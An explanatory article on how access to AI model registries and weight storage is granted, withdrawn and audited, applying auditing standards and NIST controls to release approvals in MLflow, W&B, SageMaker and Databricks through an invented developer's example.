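# Access to model registries and weight storage: how it is granted, withdrawn and audited

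## What is a registry-enforced release approval, and why does it rest on access rights?

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to what a user types. Every training run and later adjustment produces another version, so developers accumulate many of these files. They track the versions in a model registry, which records each version's approval status and which version the developer intends for production, meaning use by customers. Developers keep the files themselves in separate weight storage, a file store or cloud object store to which the registry's entries point.

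Developers often use the registry to control releases as well as to catalogue versions. Under a registry-enforced approval, software blocks the release of a version until the registry records the required approvals, so nobody has to remember the rule. But the software can only compare entries in its own records. Anyone who can alter those records, or get a model to customers by some other path, can release a version that nobody approved. The approval's effectiveness therefore depends on who holds promotion rights, which are any permissions that let someone make a given version the one customers receive.

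### From training run to served model

An invented developer, for example, has 900 staff and one registry. Its serving software, which answers customers' requests, loads whichever model version is labelled "production". Two people from a group of six must approve each release, and neither may be the person who trained the model. Under these rules, none of the 900 should be able to release a model alone.

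Suppose a researcher there finishes training version 12, and the training job writes the weights to storage. In MLflow, an open-source system for tracking and registering models, the result is a "logged" model. Registering it is a separate step that gives it a name and the next version number. The new registry entry also has to point to the weights file. *Create Model Version*, the reference page for the command that registers a version on Databricks' data platform, lists a "source" field for the file's location, which the person or program registering the model fills in. The link to the training run is optional. This is a problem for a rule like the invented developer's, because software can't bar the person who trained version 12 from approving it until someone establishes who that person is. Databricks' version record identifies whoever created the entry, but that may be a colleague who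 did not train the model.

In SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning, a version can then await approval with the status "PendingManualApproval". AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, under the project templates Amazon provides, changing that status to "Approved" starts automated deployment. Someone can make this change with one command or one choice from a dropdown menu. If someone moves a version from "Approved" to "Rejected", the pipeline deploys the latest version that is still approved. A list of people with promotion rights could therefore easily omit someone who can only reject versions, even though that person can change what customers get by rejecting newer versions until an older one is the latest approved.

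Approval can also be much weaker. An example from MLflow is the tag "validation_status:approved", attached to a model version. The tag doesn't block a release unless other software checks for it first, and it is only as reliable as the limits on who can write tags.

The last step is to assign the production label. Some registries use stages such as "Staging" and "Production"; others use an alias, a name that staff can move between versions. A team can point its production systems at the alias, and according to MLflow, reassigning it then changes the model that serves production traffic. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* also defines an alias as a mutable reference, and adds a default alias that applies when a user names no version. At the invented developer, moving the label from version 11 to version 12 is the release. The serving software looks up the label, reads the file's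 location from the entry for version 12, and loads whatever it finds there.

### The record and the file

Two of the six have now approved version 12. Their approvals apply to an entry in a database, but customers receive a file that is stored separately. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that tags and other metadata go into a database such as PostgreSQL or MySQL, while weights go into a store such as Amazon S3, which has its own credentials. A person with write access to that store could replace the file at version 12's address without changing the version number, the two approvals or the label in the registry.

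Checking the file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) would expose the swap, but only if the loading step includes the check and the person who swaps the file can't also edit the stored hash.

Registry and storage can also be less separate than they look. An MLflow server can fetch and store files for its users with a single set of storage credentials. MLflow warns that in this mode, everyone with access to the server can access the files it serves with those credentials. A deleted S3 storage bucket creates another risk, because an attacker can create a new bucket under the same name, and an unchanged registry entry will then point to the attacker's bucket. An MLflow setting guards against this by checking which account owns the bucket.

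### Automated controls, IT general controls and reliance

Auditors faced this problem long before AI, because companies have used software to enforce their accounting rules for decades. Auditors use the term "automated control" for a check that software performs, such as the registry's block on moving the production label. Automated controls depend on IT general controls, which are the controls over access, changes and operations.

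*Auditing Standard ASA 315*, from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), lists examples of controls over access, changes and operations. Access controls include approving new users, removing access when people leave or transfer, and limiting administrators. Change controls include separating the people who write a change from those who put it into production, and operations controls include controlling who can schedule automated jobs. The board also explains that, beneath the application, a person with direct database access can alter data by running a script, and administrative access to an operating system can help its holder override other controls. A database administrator at the invented developer might be able to write two approvals for version 12 straight into the table where the registry keeps them, without any approver having acted.

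The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, describes the same danger in *Auditing Standard No. 12*. The standard's list of information technology risks includes IT staff gaining privileges beyond their duties, "thereby breaking down segregation of duties", and unauthorised changes to master files. Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that no one person controls all its critical steps, which is the purpose of requiring two approvers who did not train the model.

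All this affects whether an auditor can rely on the invented developer's gate, which means treating it as effective for a period and doing less other testing because of it. An auditor who relies on the gate tests it and the general controls around it. Otherwise, the auditor has to find another control that does the same job or trace releases one by one from the file that customers received back to two valid approvals.

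PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires a financial auditor who relies on a control to have evidence that it was well designed and that it worked during the entire period of reliance, not just on the day of the test. The more the auditor relies on the control, the more persuasive the evidence has to be. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry lower risk than controls that people perform, but only if the relevant IT general controls are effective. Auditors may not infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a developer's record of never releasing an unapproved model doesn't show that its release gate is sound, since the developer may have been lucky.

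### Why one test can be enough, and what undoes it

Paragraphs B28 to B33 of the PCAOB's *AS 2201* give the standard explanation of how a test in one year can support a conclusion about the next, under the name "benchmarking". *AS 2201* governs audits of internal control over financial reporting and does not mention AI models. Applying it to model releases is an analogy, but the reasoning carries over fairly directly.

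The argument starts from the observation that an entirely automated control does not generally break down through human failure. Software that blocked a release with one approval in January should block the same release in June. So the auditor tests the control once and treats the result as a baseline. In a later year the auditor may conclude that the control is still effective without repeating the test, on these conditions:

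- General controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective.
- The auditor continues to test those general controls.
- The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

The permission is discretionary, and it does not let an auditor start by presuming that the control works. The first two conditions also take the most work to meet. Benchmarking mostly moves the work from testing the gate to testing the access and change controls around it.

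Paragraph B30 poses a difficulty for a model registry because an automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters as well as on its code. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a rate table. If someone alters the table, the interest can be wrong even though the program is unchanged.

The invented developer's gate checks each release against several such tables, which hold a list of six approvers, the required number of approvals, the trainer's name and the version's approval status. If someone adds a seventh approver, lowers the required number from two to one, or enters a colleague as the trainer, one person may be able to do what used to take two, even though the code has not changed. Anyone who can edit the approval status by hand can get an unapproved version through a gate that is working as designed. The production label is a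 greater risk, because anyone who can move it without using the gated command bypasses the gate entirely. The code is the least likely point of failure, so an auditor who checks only that it is unchanged will miss these more likely problems.

The PCAOB considers benchmarking a better fit when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, when the application changes little, and when there is a reliable report of when programs were compiled. It can work especially well for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the source code. A registry rented from a cloud company seems to meet that last condition. But the customer still chooses the approvers and the permissions, and these need closer watching than the code the vendor locks down.

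A baseline can also go out of date. The factors B33 lists for deciding whether to set a new one include the strength of access controls, the consequences of an error, and whether the assumptions behind the control still hold. The PCAOB's example is a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts, which fails once someone posts a credit. The invented developer's rule assumes that each model has one trainer. If three of the six approvers train version 13 together but the registry can record only one trainer, the software still treats the other two as eligible to approve it, and their two approvals are enough to release it.

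The analogy is limited in two ways. First, the first sentence of B28 is about *entirely* automated controls, whereas in a release approval software does the blocking but people decide whether to approve. A baseline for the block is not evidence that the approvers looked at anything. Second, however good the controls are, the PCAOB still requires financial auditors to perform substantive procedures, which are direct checks on the figures, for every relevant assertion in the accounts. For a model release, the equivalent would be a direct check that the weights in service are the approved weights. Unless an engagement includes such a check, it relies more on the approval than a financial audit relies on any control over financial reporting.

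### How weak general controls defeat the approval

The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (FISCAM), published by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is a closer fit for model releases. The current edition, from June 2026, replaces one from 2024. The manual is meant for audits of federal bodies and of outside organisations that handle information for them, so it does not bind a private developer working on its own account. Auditors can use it for performance audits, which examine how well a programme or activity works, as well as for financial audits.

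GAO distributes the full text with its *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire*. The text distinguishes user, application and general controls, and divides general controls into direct and indirect ones.

| Type of control | What it covers | At the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| User control | A check that people perform and that depends on an information system | An approver reads the test results in the registry and approves version 12 |
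| Application control | A check built into application software | The registry blocks the production label until it holds two valid approvals |
| Direct general control | Management of the applications, interfaces and data systems that the process uses | Limits on who can edit the approver list, the connection to the serving software, or the data behind the registry |
| Indirect general control | Protection of the wider environment, for one system or the whole organisation | Secure log-in, removal of leavers' accounts, limits on cloud administrators |

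GAO explains that weaknesses in indirect general controls can circumvent or impair the direct ones and lead to unauthorised changes to sensitive data and programs. At the invented developer, for example, an engineer might leave in March without anyone closing her account, which belongs to a group of cloud administrators. In May someone gets hold of her password. The account has no role in the registry and cannot approve anything, but its administrator rights let the intruder grant it write access to weight storage and replace the file behind version 12. The next time the serving software loads version 12, customers get a model that neither approver has seen, even though both approvers did their jobs and the registry enforced its rule. The failure was in closing accounts, which no one at the company would think of as part of model release.

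GAO calls this relation a control dependency, meaning that the effectiveness of one control depends on the effectiveness of others. In its example, which is close to a registry, a configurable control inside application software depends on its design and on the access and configuration controls that should prevent or detect unauthorised changes to it. The auditor therefore tests all of them before reaching a conclusion about the application control. For that control itself, the auditor may need to observe only one or a few instances. In a few minutes, the auditor could watch someone at the invented developer try and fail to release a test version, first with one approval and then with two, one of them the trainer's. How much those failures prove depends partly on the general controls over access and configuration.

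The dependency also affects the order of work. GAO allows auditors to start with general controls for the whole organisation and for each system, and test user and application controls last. If the general controls are unlikely to be effective, the auditor may skip further tests of the controls that depend on them, report the finding, and consider what other work is needed because of the added risk. An auditor who learned early that forty engineers could overwrite any file in weight storage might therefore not test the release approval at all. To skip those tests, the auditor needs an adequate understanding of which controls depend on which. Read-only access for the same engineers would be a serious problem for secrecy, but it would not let them put an unapproved file behind version 12.

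## Who can in practice promote a model or change its weights?

At the invented developer, six people may approve a release, but many more can control releases in practice. They include people who can move the production label without the gated command, change the list of approvers, point the serving software at another version or overwrite the weights file. Most of them got this access for unrelated reasons. If an auditor asked who controls releases, management would probably name only the six approvers.

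A release involves five kinds of rights: to register a version, approve it, move the production label to it, serve it to customers, and manage everyone's permissions. When duties are segregated, whoever registers a version can't also approve and release it. The right to move the label usually matters most, because moving it is often what releases the version.

### MLflow gives most of these rights together

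MLflow grants access at four levels, READ, USE, EDIT and MANAGE, and each includes the ones before it. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, registering a version, tagging it, changing its stage and setting an alias all require permission to update, which comes with EDIT. Someone with EDIT on a model can therefore register a new version, tag it "validation_status:approved" and move the production alias to it, in three commands and without involving anyone else.

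EDIT is also easy to get. On a server with default settings, any logged-in user can create a registered model. The creator automatically receives MANAGE on it, which includes the right to grant permissions to others. A researcher who created the entry for an experiment two years ago may therefore still decide who can move the production alias. Everyone else has READ by default. Administrators bypass every check, even if someone has set their permission to none.

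MLflow 3.17 made finer divisions of access possible by adding a DENY level and separate grants for nested resources, such as the versions inside a registered model. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's announcements, dates the release to 7 October 2026.

According to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, before version 3.17 the server applied the highest of a user's grants, so a team with EDIT on every model had EDIT on the production model too. An administrator can now add a DENY for that one model, which overrides any ordinary grant. But DENY also removes the right to read, so the team can't load the production model or view its entry.

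Version-level grants are more useful for segregating duties, because they allow a researcher to create a model without controlling everything in it. For actions on versions, a version-level grant overrides the user's permission on the model, whether it is higher or lower. Someone with MANAGE on a model but only READ on its versions can't edit those versions. They can't lift the restriction either, because only a higher administrator can issue version-level grants.

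It is less clear whether a version-level grant can separate permission to register a version from permission to label it. MLflow's guide to roles does not specify whether setting an alias counts as an operation on the model or on the version. The address of the command for setting an alias is grouped with those for model operations, which suggests that someone with READ on the model and EDIT on versions could edit a version but not move the production alias. A developer that wants to rely on this separation should try it on a test server first.

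Version-level grants can also give more access than an administrator intends. MLflow doesn't allow a grant to be limited to one version, so each grant covers the versions of every model the user can read. On a server with default settings, everyone can read every model, so a version-level EDIT grant lets its holder edit every model version in the registry.

Neither feature restricts administrators. Larger MLflow installations have separate workspaces for different teams, and each workspace has managers who are exempt from DENY. Whoever creates a workspace automatically becomes one of its managers, unless MLflow's default roles are switched off.

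Effective access can also change without anyone editing a grant. Release 3.18, from November 2026, changed how some databases match grants to model names when the capitalisation differs. According to Releasebot, administrators have to save those grants again under the stored spelling. Until they do, any DENY among those grants may not apply.

### Registries that reserve the production label

Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial platform for tracking experiments and models, separates registering from labelling more clearly. W&B's *Configure registry access* sets out four roles. Members can link new versions to the registry and add ordinary aliases. Only Admins can assign roles and add or remove a "protected" alias. If researchers are Members and the production alias is protected, a researcher can propose a version but can't release it, while an Admin can do both alone.

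The protection applies only to aliases that an Admin has listed as protected. Sample code in W&B's *Reference an artifact version with aliases* attaches "production-us" and "production-eu" as ordinary aliases, which any Member could move. W&B also moves the alias "latest" automatically to each newly linked version. If the serving software loads "latest", any Member can promote a version to production by linking it. An auditor therefore needs to know which alias the serving software loads.

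A person's effective role in a W&B registry can be higher than the one an Admin assigned to them. W&B applies the highest of the person's own role, the roles of their teams and, unless the registry is restricted, the organisation's default role for that registry. Someone assigned the Viewer role becomes an Admin if they belong to a team with the Admin role, so whoever manages that team's membership can create registry administrators. The membership page shows the effective role in light grey beside the assigned one. An auditor who receives only the assigned roles may miss several Admins.

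Being the named owner of a W&B registry gives someone no extra rights. In Unity Catalog, the system that Databricks uses to manage permissions on data and models, ownership is the main way to get control of the production label. Databricks' *Upgrade ML workflows to target models in Unity Catalog* lists the privileges:

- CREATE MODEL lets someone create a registered model.
- CREATE MODEL VERSION lets someone other than the owner add a version.
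- EXECUTE lets someone load or deploy the model.
- Setting an alias requires ownership of the model.

Databricks' *Model Alias* adds that metastore admins, who manage the top-level container for all data and models, can also set aliases. A researcher with CREATE MODEL VERSION can register version 13 but can't give it the production alias, although in practice there are several ways around this restriction.

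One way to gain the right to move a model's production alias is to become the model's owner. Databricks' *Manage Unity Catalog object ownership* explains that the person who creates an object is its first owner, and that the owner can also be a group, which would give all its members the right to move the alias. Anyone with the MANAGE privilege can transfer ownership too. To limit escalation, Databricks lets MANAGE holders transfer a model only to themselves or to a group they belong to, but they can still take ownership and then move the production alias. MANAGE also passes down from containers, so someone who has it on a whole catalog can take over any model inside.

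Automation can also promote a model. Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* describes a feature, still in preview, that evaluates each new version, waits for approval and then deploys it. The job starts automatically when someone registers a version, and it runs with the model owner's credentials. Databricks warns that anyone who can create versions can therefore run arbitrary code as part of the job. If those credentials allow changes to the production alias, a researcher with permission to create versions, one of the narrowest privileges, may be able to release a model alone. Databricks recommends running the job under a service identity with minimal permissions.

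The same feature offers the closest equivalent to the invented developer's rule. An approver sets a tag on the version, and the job continues only if the tag is there. With "governed" tags, an administrator can restrict who may set each one. A developer could require one tag from its legal team and another from its security team, and could bar the model's owner from setting either. But the owner can still release a model without approval by moving the production alias directly or disconnecting the job from the model.

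Some releases don't involve the alias. A serving endpoint is the address to which applications send their requests, and Databricks' *Update config of a serving endpoint* identifies the model behind it by name and version number. Someone who can edit the production endpoint and has EXECUTE on the model could apparently promote version 13 by switching customers to it, while the production alias still points to version 12.

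Other products grant control of endpoints quite widely. According to Cloudera's *Managing Model Endpoint permissions using UI*, an endpoint's creator and everyone with the general MLAdmin or MLUser role get Manage access by default, the level needed to change the endpoint's permissions. If a developer kept this default, ordinary users of its machine-learning platform could decide who controls the endpoint that customers use.

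### Conditions on the stage of a release

In Amazon SageMaker, administrators instead write a policy for each role and can attach conditions to it. AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* gives sample policies for three roles. A data scientist can approve a model for development and request approval for quality assurance. A quality assurance specialist can approve or reject the model at that stage and request approval for production. Only a lead engineer can approve or reject it for production.

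The samples stop a data scientist from approving a model for production, but a single lead engineer can approve one. The samples also depend on each person having only one role. Someone who can use all three roles can take a version from development to production alone, and so can an administrator who can edit the policies.

The sample policies restrict the model's lifecycle stage, but Amazon's deployment templates use a separate field, the approval status, to trigger deployment. The UpdateModelPackage command changes both. A data scientist might send a request that meets the condition on the development stage but also sets the approval status to "Approved", which would start deployment. A developer that uses both fields has to restrict both, or make deployment depend on the lifecycle stage alone. AWS also notes that changing a version from "Rejected" to "Approved" starts deployment under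 the templates, so one command can deploy a version that reviewers turned down.

Administrators also have to check stage names, because SageMaker lets them define their own. The explanation of the sample policies calls the middle stage "QA", but the policies use "Staging". A rule that forbids researchers to set a model's stage to "Production" won't block deployment if the pipeline responds to "Prod".

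Red Hat OpenShift AI has one of the coarsest divisions, since one grant covers registering, editing and deploying models.

| Registry | Register a version | Approve | Move the production label | Serve | Administer | Can one person do all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | EDIT | EDIT, if approval is a tag | EDIT | Depends on separate serving software | MANAGE for one model; administrators for all | Yes, within the registry; the model's creator can by default |
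| W&B | Member | No separate approval right among the registry roles | Admin if the alias is protected, otherwise Member | Depends on separate serving software | Admin | Yes, within the registry; any Admin can |
| AWS SageMaker | A role that can create model versions | A role that can set the relevant status | The same role, if the status triggers deployment | Pipeline or cloud permissions | Whoever writes the policies | Yes, if one person has several roles or can edit the policies |
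| Red Hat OpenShift AI | The general grant | No separate right under the general grant | The general grant | The general grant | Platform administrators | Yes, apart from administration |
| Databricks Unity Catalog | Owner or CREATE MODEL VERSION | Permission to set the approval tag | Owner or metastore admin | EXECUTE and control of the endpoint | Owner, MANAGE or metastore admin | Yes; a governed tag can bar the owner from approving, but not from moving the alias |

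These permission systems determine whether a particular person may do a particular thing. Unlike the invented developer's gate, none of them counts approvals. Enforcing a rule that two people must agree therefore requires additional software, such as a deployment job with two governed tags, and the rule works only if nobody can bypass that software.

### Below the registry

An auditor can learn little from the registry's permissions about who can change the weight files. To find out who could replace version 12's weights, the auditor first has to know which copy the serving software loads. The Databricks version record contains two addresses, one for the training job's source files and one for Unity Catalog's stored copy. Overwriting the source files after registration probably doesn't affect the stored copy, so the auditor needs to find out who has write access to the second address. Databricks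 takes that location from the settings of the schema, catalog or metastore that contains the model, so several models may well share a store, and one write permission could cover all of them.

MLflow keeps its users and their permissions in a database, which by default is a file in the directory where the server was started. Anyone who can write to that file could make themselves an administrator, even with no previous role in MLflow. Whoever runs the server can also turn authentication off by restarting it without one option. MLflow keeps the stored permissions and applies them again when authentication is turned back on, so the permission list could look the same before and after a period when anyone who could reach the server had full control of the registry.

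MLflow also creates a built-in administrator account with a default password published in its documentation. The project recommends changing the password as soon as possible. Until someone does, anyone who can reach the login page can log in as an administrator. MLflow also sets no limit on login attempts.

The administrator of the encryption key for a weights file may be able to let other people decrypt the file, or disable the key so that the serving software can't load version 12. If the operations team responds by going back to version 11, the administrator has changed which model customers receive. But the administrator can't replace the file without write access to the store. Signing keys are more dangerous because, if the serving software accepts any file with a valid signature, someone with both the signing key and write access can substitute a different file.

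Cloud administrators can usually give themselves all of these rights. They can grant write access to storage, as the intruder with the former engineer's account did. They can also change who may use a key, open the registry's database or replace the serving software. It matters little whether they have done so yet, because the grant might take a minute and they could remove it afterwards. An auditor should count them as able to change a release unless a separate team has set limits that they can't lift, in which case the auditor should count that team instead.

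### Read access and write access

People who can read the weights can steal them, and anyone with a copy could run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. But only write access undermines the registry's approvals, so an auditor should keep separate lists of who has read access and who has write access. A combined list would make the number of people who can affect a release look far larger than it is, and might hide the few who matter most.

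More people can usually read a model's files than change them. In MLflow, the default READ permission is enough to look up where to download a version's files. Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference* confirms that EXECUTE on a model includes downloading its files, so an application team that only needs to run a model can also copy it. In W&B, Restricted Viewers can see a model's entry but can't download its files, while Viewers can. However, W&B applies the role a person has in the registry they are using, so if a developer links the same model to two registries, a Restricted Viewer in one may be able to download it from the other.

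Software flaws have also widened read access beyond what the permissions allowed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in MLflow up to version 3.9.0 that let any logged-in user list every model version. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 3.15.0, that let users read other people's files without READ permission. As described, neither flaw let anyone replace weights or move an alias. They would matter much more to someone investigating a theft than to someone checking whether the released version was the approved one.

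In MLflow and Databricks, anyone who can write can also read. Every MLflow permission level that allows updates also allows reading. Databricks has separate READ FILES and WRITE FILES privileges for external storage, but a person with only WRITE FILES gets an error when they try to write. Cloud storage often allows writing without reading, so an administrator can let a training job add files that it can't read back.

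Read access can sometimes turn into write access. MLflow lets users save their username and password in an unencrypted file, protected only by the computer's file permissions. Anyone who can read a model owner's file can log in as the owner and move the production alias. Read access to the credentials of someone who can release a model therefore belongs on the release list, even though read access to weights belongs on the theft list.

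### How to calculate effective access

Effective access is everything a person or program can do once all their roles, ownerships, inherited rights and storage permissions are combined. The easiest place to start is with actions, because role names can be misleading. At the invented developer, five actions can change the model that customers receive:

- approving a version
- changing the approver list or the required number of approvals
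- moving the production label
- pointing the serving software at another version
- replacing the weights file

For each action, the auditor finds every permission that allows it and every identity that has that permission. The auditor expands groups and teams into their members and includes permissions that come from containers, defaults and administrator status. An identity can be a person's account or one used by software, such as a release pipeline.

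The next step is to add the rights that each identity could give itself. In Unity Catalog, for example, an engineer with MANAGE can obtain ownership. An engineer's effective access consists of the rights they have now, any further rights those let them obtain, and so on until no new rights appear. If it includes any of the five actions, the engineer can affect a release.

Suppose an engineer owns the Unity Catalog schema that contains the invented developer's production model. A schema works like a folder, and she owns this one because she set it up for a data project. Databricks says that a schema's owner doesn't automatically have every privilege on the objects inside it but can grant herself those privileges. She can therefore give herself MANAGE on the model, make herself its owner, and set its production alias. This means R includes the ability to release the model even though R₀ contained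 no right on it.

Some registries can do part of the calculation. MLflow has a command that returns a user's permission on a resource by the same method as the live check, so using it is safer than adding up roles by hand. But the result shows only the user's current permission, not whether the user can edit the permission database or has a colleague's password.

The access that a grant gives can also change while the list of grants stays the same. If someone has ALL PRIVILEGES in Unity Catalog, the command that lists permissions returns only that phrase. Databricks works out what it covers at each check, so existing holders generally get any new privilege automatically. On a model, ALL PRIVILEGES currently covers loading it, tagging it and registering new versions, but not the MANAGE privilege. Where approval is an ordinary tag, anyone with ALL PRIVILEGES can therefore register a version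 and mark it as approved.

The calculation needs a limit, because a help-desk worker who can reset passwords could in principle take over any account, and so could a thief with an approver's unlocked laptop. A reasonable limit is to count what each identity can do alone through the systems' ordinary functions, and to treat stolen accounts as a separate risk. Password resets for approvers and administrators are a borderline case, and I would include them if one employee can do one without a second check.

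### Six approvers and 37 identities

At the invented developer, an auditor who follows these steps finds five groups: six approvers, four registry administrators, nine model owners, 11 cloud administrators and 15 identities that can write to weight storage. That makes 45 entries, but some people appear more than once. Two approvers also own models, three registry administrators are also cloud administrators, and the 15 identities include two model owners and one cloud administrator.

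| Group | Entries | Already counted | New identities | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Registry administrators | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Model owners | 9 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| Cloud administrators | 11 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Identities that can write to storage | 15 | 3 | 12 | 37 |
| Total | 45 | 8 | 37 | 37 |

Excluding the eight duplicates, 37 identities can affect a release. Six of them (about 16%) are on the official list. The other 31 include people, training jobs and release pipelines.

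Four of the six approvers have no other relevant right, so each of them needs a second approver to release anything. If model owners can move the production label directly, as they can in Unity Catalog, each of the other 33 identities can change what customers receive without anyone else's approval. In that case, the two-person approval rule constrains only four of the 37 identities.

If the developer removed write access to storage from all 15 identities, 12 would drop off the list and three would stay on it through their other rights. Of the 25 left, approvers would make up 24%, a larger share than now. If model owners also lost the ability to move the production label, seven more would drop off, leaving 18. A third of those would be approvers, and the other 12 would be registry or cloud administrators, whose access is harder to remove because someone has to keep the systems running.

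## How are these rights granted, changed and withdrawn as people join, move and leave?

Many of the 37 identities at the invented developer got their rights for a good reason that no longer applies. Companies manage staff access through a joiner-mover-leaver process, which grants, changes and withdraws rights as people join, change jobs and leave. It tends to work best for joiners, because new employees who lack access they need will ask for it, whereas few people ask to lose access they no longer need.

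Two US government documents, SP 800-53 and GAO's *FISCAM*, set out what the process should include. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The access section of *FISCAM* covers many of the same points and explains how an auditor can test them. SP 800-53 leaves most time limits for each organisation to set, so a developer could follow it and still allow a month to close a leaver's account.

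### Joiners

At the invented developer, a new release engineer needs permission to edit the production model's entry. Her manager files a request that names the model, the right and the reason. The model's owner approves the request, an administrator grants the right, and the developer keeps a record of who asked, who approved and when.

NIST's account management control, AC-2, covers most of these steps. The organisation decides in advance which kinds of account it allows and what conditions people must meet to join a group or role. Designated people approve each new account, and requests for administrator rights get extra scrutiny. Other controls require the organisation to screen people and have them sign access agreements before giving them access. Under GAO's manual, an auditor selects some of the accounts created during the period under audit and checks that the agreements were signed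 first. The auditor also considers whether administrators raise questionable approvals with the resource's owner or simply carry them out.

The owner's approval matters because the manager may know the engineer's job but not that EDIT permission on an MLflow model lets her move the production alias. Approvers should also check what the engineer can already do. GAO asks whether people's authorised access is compatible with segregation of duties, and one of its sample controls is to list incompatible duties in position descriptions. For example, a researcher's description could state that she may not approve releases.

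In Unity Catalog, a request sent to a model's technical owner may reach a researcher who created the model but stopped working on it years ago. It's safer for the developer to name an accountable person for each production model.

Many rights are granted without a request. In MLflow, only administrators and workspace managers can create roles, but anyone with MANAGE permission on a model, including its creator, can grant a colleague access to it directly with one command. A developer that carefully records role assignments could still miss all of these direct grants.

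Cloud permissions can have the same effect. According to Microsoft's *Manage users*, anyone with Azure's built-in Contributor or Owner role automatically becomes an Azure Databricks workspace administrator when they click "Launch Workspace" in the Azure portal. Someone may have approved the Azure role for unrelated work without knowing that it also gave administrator rights in Databricks.

Groups make it harder to tell from the record who has access. When a Databricks workspace takes its users automatically from Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, adding a group also gives access to everyone in the groups nested inside it. According to Microsoft, the group's page displays only the first level of nesting. An approval for one group may therefore cover people the approver never saw listed, including anyone who joins a subgroup later.

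### Movers

Access is hardest to manage when people move within the organization. When someone leaves, all their access should end, so software can handle most of the removal, but someone has to decide which access a mover should keep. Comparing the registry's accounts with HR's list of leavers won't find access that a mover should have lost, because the mover is still employed and has a valid account.

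NIST's control on transfers, PS-5, requires organisations to review whether people who change position still need their current access, adjust it to fit the new job, and notify the relevant staff. It applies to transfers that are permanent or long enough to justify the effort. A researcher lent to the release team for three weeks may not be covered, and may keep any access rights she gained there.

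It is also unclear who should do the review. The former manager knows what the mover used to do, and the new manager knows what she needs now, but neither may know what rights she has. Tarleton State University's version of the control, *PS-5*, gives responsibility to the resource's owner, the former manager "and/or" the new manager, so each can assume that someone else has done the review. In the case that matters most for model releases, the resource's owner may be the mover herself.

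Suppose a researcher at the invented developer created the production model's entry in Unity Catalog two years ago and still owns it. On 1 June she joins the release team and replaces one of the six approvers. If requests for access to the model go to its owner, she may approve her own request.

She can now both submit and approve a version that a colleague trained, because the gate bars only the person who did the training. She then needs only one other person's approval, though the developer wanted two people besides the submitter to agree to a release. As the model's owner, she can also skip the approvals by moving the production alias directly. Each of her rights was reasonable when she got it, and a reviewer who looked only at the newest one would find nothing wrong.

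The developer could prevent this by removing her old rights first, transferring the model to a group that doesn't include her before making her an approver. If it made her an approver first and the transfer took two weeks, she would have both the old and new rights for those two weeks. Her old team may want her to keep some access for a handover, but she can finish that before she starts approving releases.

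When a researcher changes teams, giving her a narrower role doesn't remove the wider one she had. MLflow applies the highest of a user's ordinary grants, so if she has EDIT from her old team and gets READ from her new one, she still has EDIT. Direct grants also remain when an administrator removes her from her old team's role, and they still apply if someone renames the model.

MLflow has a command that lists every grant a user holds across all roles, and running it each time someone moves would catch most of this. Platform administrator status is a setting on the user's account, not a grant, so the developer should check it separately.

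Rights that come only from a group are much easier to withdraw. With automatic syncing from Entra ID, Databricks refreshes a person's groups when they log in through a browser, if the last sync was more than five minutes ago. For other activity, such as using a token, the interval is 40 minutes. When an employee changes roles and the company removes her from her old group, she should therefore lose that group's rights within the hour, but any right granted to her directly stays until someone deletes it.

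### Leavers

When someone leaves, NIST's control PS-4 requires the organisation to disable their access within a set time, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview and recover its property. The organisation must also keep its own access to whatever the person controlled. Under AC-2, it should also tell account managers about the departure within a set time and coordinate account management with its HR procedures. If the organisation is dismissing someone, NIST suggests considering whether to disable their accounts before telling them.

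The set time can be hard to find. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, which reproduces these controls for the US government's cloud service approval programme, doesn't specify a time limit for PS-4 either. It requires automatic notices or automatic disabling only in Class D, the baseline with the most requirements. The version of AC-2 for US criminal justice systems is stricter. As myctrl.tools reproduces it, account managers must be told of a departure or transfer within one day.

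Most companies first disable the leaver's single sign-on account, the one login that opens many of their systems. That may be enough for systems that check with the sign-on service each time someone uses them, but there are often other ways to get into a model registry.

| What the leaver may still have | Why disabling sign-on may not end it | What does end it |
|---|---|---|
| A personal token | The registry may check the token without consulting the sign-on service | Revoking the token |
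| A local registry account | It has its own password | Disabling the account in the registry |
| A shared password | The leaver still knows it | Changing the password |
| Direct grants | The registry stores them under the username | Deleting each grant |
| Ownership of a model | The registry stores it with the model | Transferring the model |

Personal tokens are strings of characters that people create to let their scripts use a system without a password. A token can have its own expiry date and may sit in several scripts, on a laptop or in a shared folder. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns that removing a user does not revoke their tokens unless the company has explicitly connected the two.

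When automatic syncing is on in Databricks on Azure, deleting someone from Entra ID deactivates their Databricks account at the next sync, and their tokens stop working. But Databricks doesn't revoke the tokens, and recommends that administrators do so. If the company turns syncing off, existing users keep their access, and removals from Entra ID no longer sync to Databricks. Someone who leaves could then still have a working token, even if HR and the IT department had both completed their checklists.

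MLflow's built-in login uses its own passwords unless the developer plugs in another authentication method, so disabling someone's company login does not stop their MLflow password from working.

Direct grants and ownership are different because they have no effect while the leaver has no working account, but take effect again if she gets one. HPE's *Defining RBACs on MLflow Experiments* documents this for Ezmeral, a data platform that includes MLflow. If an administrator deletes a user and later adds him again under the same name, he gets back his old permissions on experiments and models. Ezmeral keeps these permissions even after what HPE calls a hard delete, so an administrator has to remove each one explicitly.

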